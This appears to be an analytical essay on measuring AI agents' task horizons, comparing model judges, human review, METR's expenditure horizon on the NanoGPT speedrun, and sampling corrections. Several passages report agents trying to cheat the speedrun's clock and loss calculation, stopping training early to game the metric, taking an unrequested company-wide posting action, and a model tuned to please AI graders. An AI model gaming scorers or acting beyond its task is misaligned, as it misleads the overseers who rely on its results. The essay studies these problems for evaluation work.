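GPT-5.5 was the best judge by the researchers' measure, which averages accuracy on good runs and accuracy on bad runs, with a score of 80.9%. Claude Opus 4.7 scored only 76.0% but would give the most accurate 50% horizon, because the good runs it rejects nearly offset the bad runs it accepts. Qwen accepts 38.5% of bad runs, so an agent that truly succeeds 21% of the time would have a measured pass rate of 50%. The choice of judge alone could change the horizon more than ninefold.

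These cases are harder than most an evaluator would meet. On the other 683, each of the three judges averaged more than 92%. The failures are also near misses that people recorded, and a judge would probably find it easier to spot an agent that crashed or got stuck in a loop. On the other hand, Lù and colleagues removed the most debatable successes. They dropped 327 of the 850 recordings in which annotators had tried to fulfill an instruction, because reviewers raised doubts that nobody could resolve. They didn't measure how often independent reviewers agree, but the unresolved doubts suggest that people often can't tell whether a long task went exactly as requested.

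GPT-5.5 cost about 40 cents per judgment. The human reviewers spent 2.9 hours on each recording over two rounds. At METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, that time would cost $145, about 360 times as much.

The judges were worst at noticing unwanted side effects, where the agent does what was asked but also does something harmful. GPT-5.5 rejected the run and named a side effect as the reason in only 24% of such cases, and no other judge that used tools exceeded 12.1%. Claude Opus 4.7 passed a run in which the agent finished a project-management task and then posted an update to a company-wide channel. Maintainers also rejected agents' code for damage to other parts of a project, so model judges may miss some of the faults that led METR to consult people.

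An agent can also learn what earns a high score from a judge. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a commentary on the model OpenAI released in November, thezvi finds it very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one writer's impression, but we should expect it if developers reward models with scores from similar judges. A judge that was accurate on last year's agents may then score this year's too generously, which would make the horizon appear to grow faster than it does.

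### METR's expenditure horizon

In July 2026, METR (2026) proposed a measure without a pass mark, the expenditure horizon. It is the amount of money at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. Below that amount the agent would achieve more, and above it the person would.

METR finds the horizon by drawing two curves of improvement against spending, one for agents and one for people. Agents typically make quick progress and then stall, while people keep improving at a steadier rate. The agent's curve therefore starts above the human one and later falls below it, and the horizon is where they cross. The calculation uses the whole range of scores instead of a threshold, so METR expects to need fewer runs to tell two models apart.

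METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, the contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Two leading contributors told METR how long they had worked on six of their records, and a model estimated the effort behind the rest. METR concluded that each 1% speed-up took about 16 hours. At $150 an hour, that comes to $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

The six models started from a version of the code that trained in about 86 seconds. The two whose gains turned out to be noise had a horizon of $0, and the other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. METR varied the estimate of human costs and showed that these figures depend heavily on it.

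| Assumed human cost of a 1% speed-up | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold change in the assumed human cost changes Claude Opus 4.8's horizon 120-fold. METR still trusts the comparison between models more than the absolute horizons, and the two models' horizons stay fairly close in every row.

Dividing an expenditure horizon by the wage converts it into hours, so $3,300 becomes 22 hours of a person's work. METR calls this conversion awkward because computing for experiments made up 70 to 90% of most agents' spending. The result would also describe only one problem, whereas a time horizon summarizes a whole suite. And if agents no longer stall sooner than people do, the curves may never cross, in which case there would be no expenditure horizon to convert.

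The method still needs an automatic metric. METR says that the quantity to improve must be well defined and cheap to check, and that many parts of AI research don't meet these conditions. Training NanoGPT takes less than two minutes, but the timing is noisy, so METR reran each claimed improvement more than 40 times. Checking an improvement to the training of a leading model could cost millions of dollars. For a task such as designing a useful evaluation, nobody has a quantity that measures improvement.

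Agents can also game the metric. In early versions of the trial, agents tried to cheat, so METR moved the clock and the loss calculation into files the agents couldn't edit. Some agents then stopped training as soon as the loss first reached the target, which shortens the time without improving the method. The contest's maintainer would reject such changes. Ideas the maintainer would merge accounted for about 60% of Claude Opus 4.8's 1.5% speed-up and half of GPT-5.5's 1% speed-up. Counting only those ideas reduces the value of Claude Opus 4.8's work at METR's rate from $3,750 to $2,250.

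METR seems to regard the speedrun as a supplement to judged tasks, not a replacement. Its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 used five tasks, including a budget version of the speedrun and a collection of rated conceptual arguments (METR, 2026).

The methods differ in cost by a factor of several hundred, and the cheaper ones have the more serious weaknesses.

| Method | Who or what judges | Cost of one judgment | Consistency | How it can go wrong | Time horizon |
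|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind comparison | Experts in the occupation | $86 | Two experts agree 71% of the time | Style reveals the author, and polish hides errors | Only while agents are worse than professionals |
| Acceptance by a client's standard | People who stand in for the client | Rises with the size of the project | Uninformative while most work fails | Reviewers may miss hidden faults | Yes, once agents pass enough projects |
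| Model judge | A language model, often with a rubric | About $0.40 | 81% average accuracy on hard cases | Misses side effects, and agents can learn to please it | Yes, but errors can move it several-fold |
| Expenditure horizon | A program that measures progress | The computing needed for repeated runs | High, apart from noise in the measurement | Agents tune their work to the metric | No, it gives dollars |

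### Checking a random sample by hand

An evaluator can have a model score all the work and use a few human judgments to correct its scores. METR did this when it estimated the human effort behind the speedrun. Claude Opus 4.6 estimated the hours behind every record from the code changes. The contributors' own figures for six records added up to 1.58 times the model's, so METR multiplied all the model's estimates by 1.58. The correction is rough because it uses only six records, and its 95% interval ran from 1.07 to 2.62.

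The same approach can correct a pass rate. A program first scores every run. People then review a random sample of the runs that passed, and the evaluator multiplies the pass rate by the share of the sample that the reviewers accept. If 60% of runs pass and reviewers accept 70% of the sample, the corrected rate is 0.6 × 0.7 = 42%.

The uncertainty depends mostly on the number of reviews. The standard error of an accepted share *a* from *n* reviews is √(*a*(1 − *a*)/*n*). With 50 reviews, that is 6.5 points, or 3.9 points after multiplying by the 60% pass rate. The 95% margin is about twice that. With 200 reviews, every margin is half as wide. The last column uses METR's curve with a slope of 0.6, assumes that reviewers accept the same share at every length, and starts from a four-hour horizon on the program's scores.

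| Reviews | Accepted share | Corrected pass rate | Corrected horizon | Cost at one hour and $50 per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 57 to 83% | 34 to 50% | 26 minutes to 2 hours 27 minutes | $2,500 |
| 200 | 64 to 76% | 38 to 46% | 54 minutes to 1 hour 55 minutes | $10,000 |

Fifty reviews can show that the program's 60% is too high, but they leave the horizon uncertain by a factor of almost six. Two hundred reviews reduce the uncertainty to a factor of about two, for roughly 15% of the cost of reviewing every run. METR's confidence intervals for recent models are wider than a factor of two, so reviewing many more runs would add little precision.

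The margins assume that the reviewed runs are independent. Six runs by one agent on the same task tend to resemble one another, so the evaluator should spread the sample over as many tasks as possible. Most of the sample should come from tasks near the agent's horizon, because the acceptance rate at those lengths determines where the corrected curve crosses 50%.

Reviewing a sample of failed runs would reveal good work that the scorer rejected. If reviewers accepted 5% of these runs, the corrected rate would rise by two points, to 44% (0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02). Failed runs need fewer reviews because reviewers accept few of them, so the verdicts vary less. With these numbers, about three quarters of the reviews should go to passing runs.

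Reviewers make mistakes too, so the evaluator should mix successful human attempts into the sample as a control, as METR did in its March study.

Random sampling also makes the result harder to game. An agent can raise its pass rate by exploiting the scorer, but if reviewers recognize the exploit, the accepted share falls and most of the gain disappears. METR now tries to catch every dishonest run, but an evaluator who uses random sampling can instead estimate how common such runs are.

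A model judge can score tasks that no program can, provided that people review a sample of both the runs it accepts and the runs it rejects. Suppose the judge accepts 40% of runs, and reviewers find that 85% of the accepted runs and 20% of the rejected runs were good. GPT-5.5's error rates in *AgentHorizon* would produce roughly these figures. The corrected success rate is 0.4 × 0.85 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 46%. With 200 reviews split evenly between accepted and rejected runs, the margin of error is about 5.5 percentage points, compared with 6.9 if people had reviewed 200 random runs without the judge. The judge therefore saves some reviewing, but the accuracy of the result still depends mainly on the human reviews.

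Such a design would let METR admit tasks like evaluation design with a few hundred hours of review per model. It would still need people to do the tasks and reviewers to accept their work, since otherwise the tasks would have no measured length. In GDPval, an expert needed 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to judge one, so the human attempts would take more time per task than the reviews. METR would need the human attempts only once, while every new model would need its own reviews.
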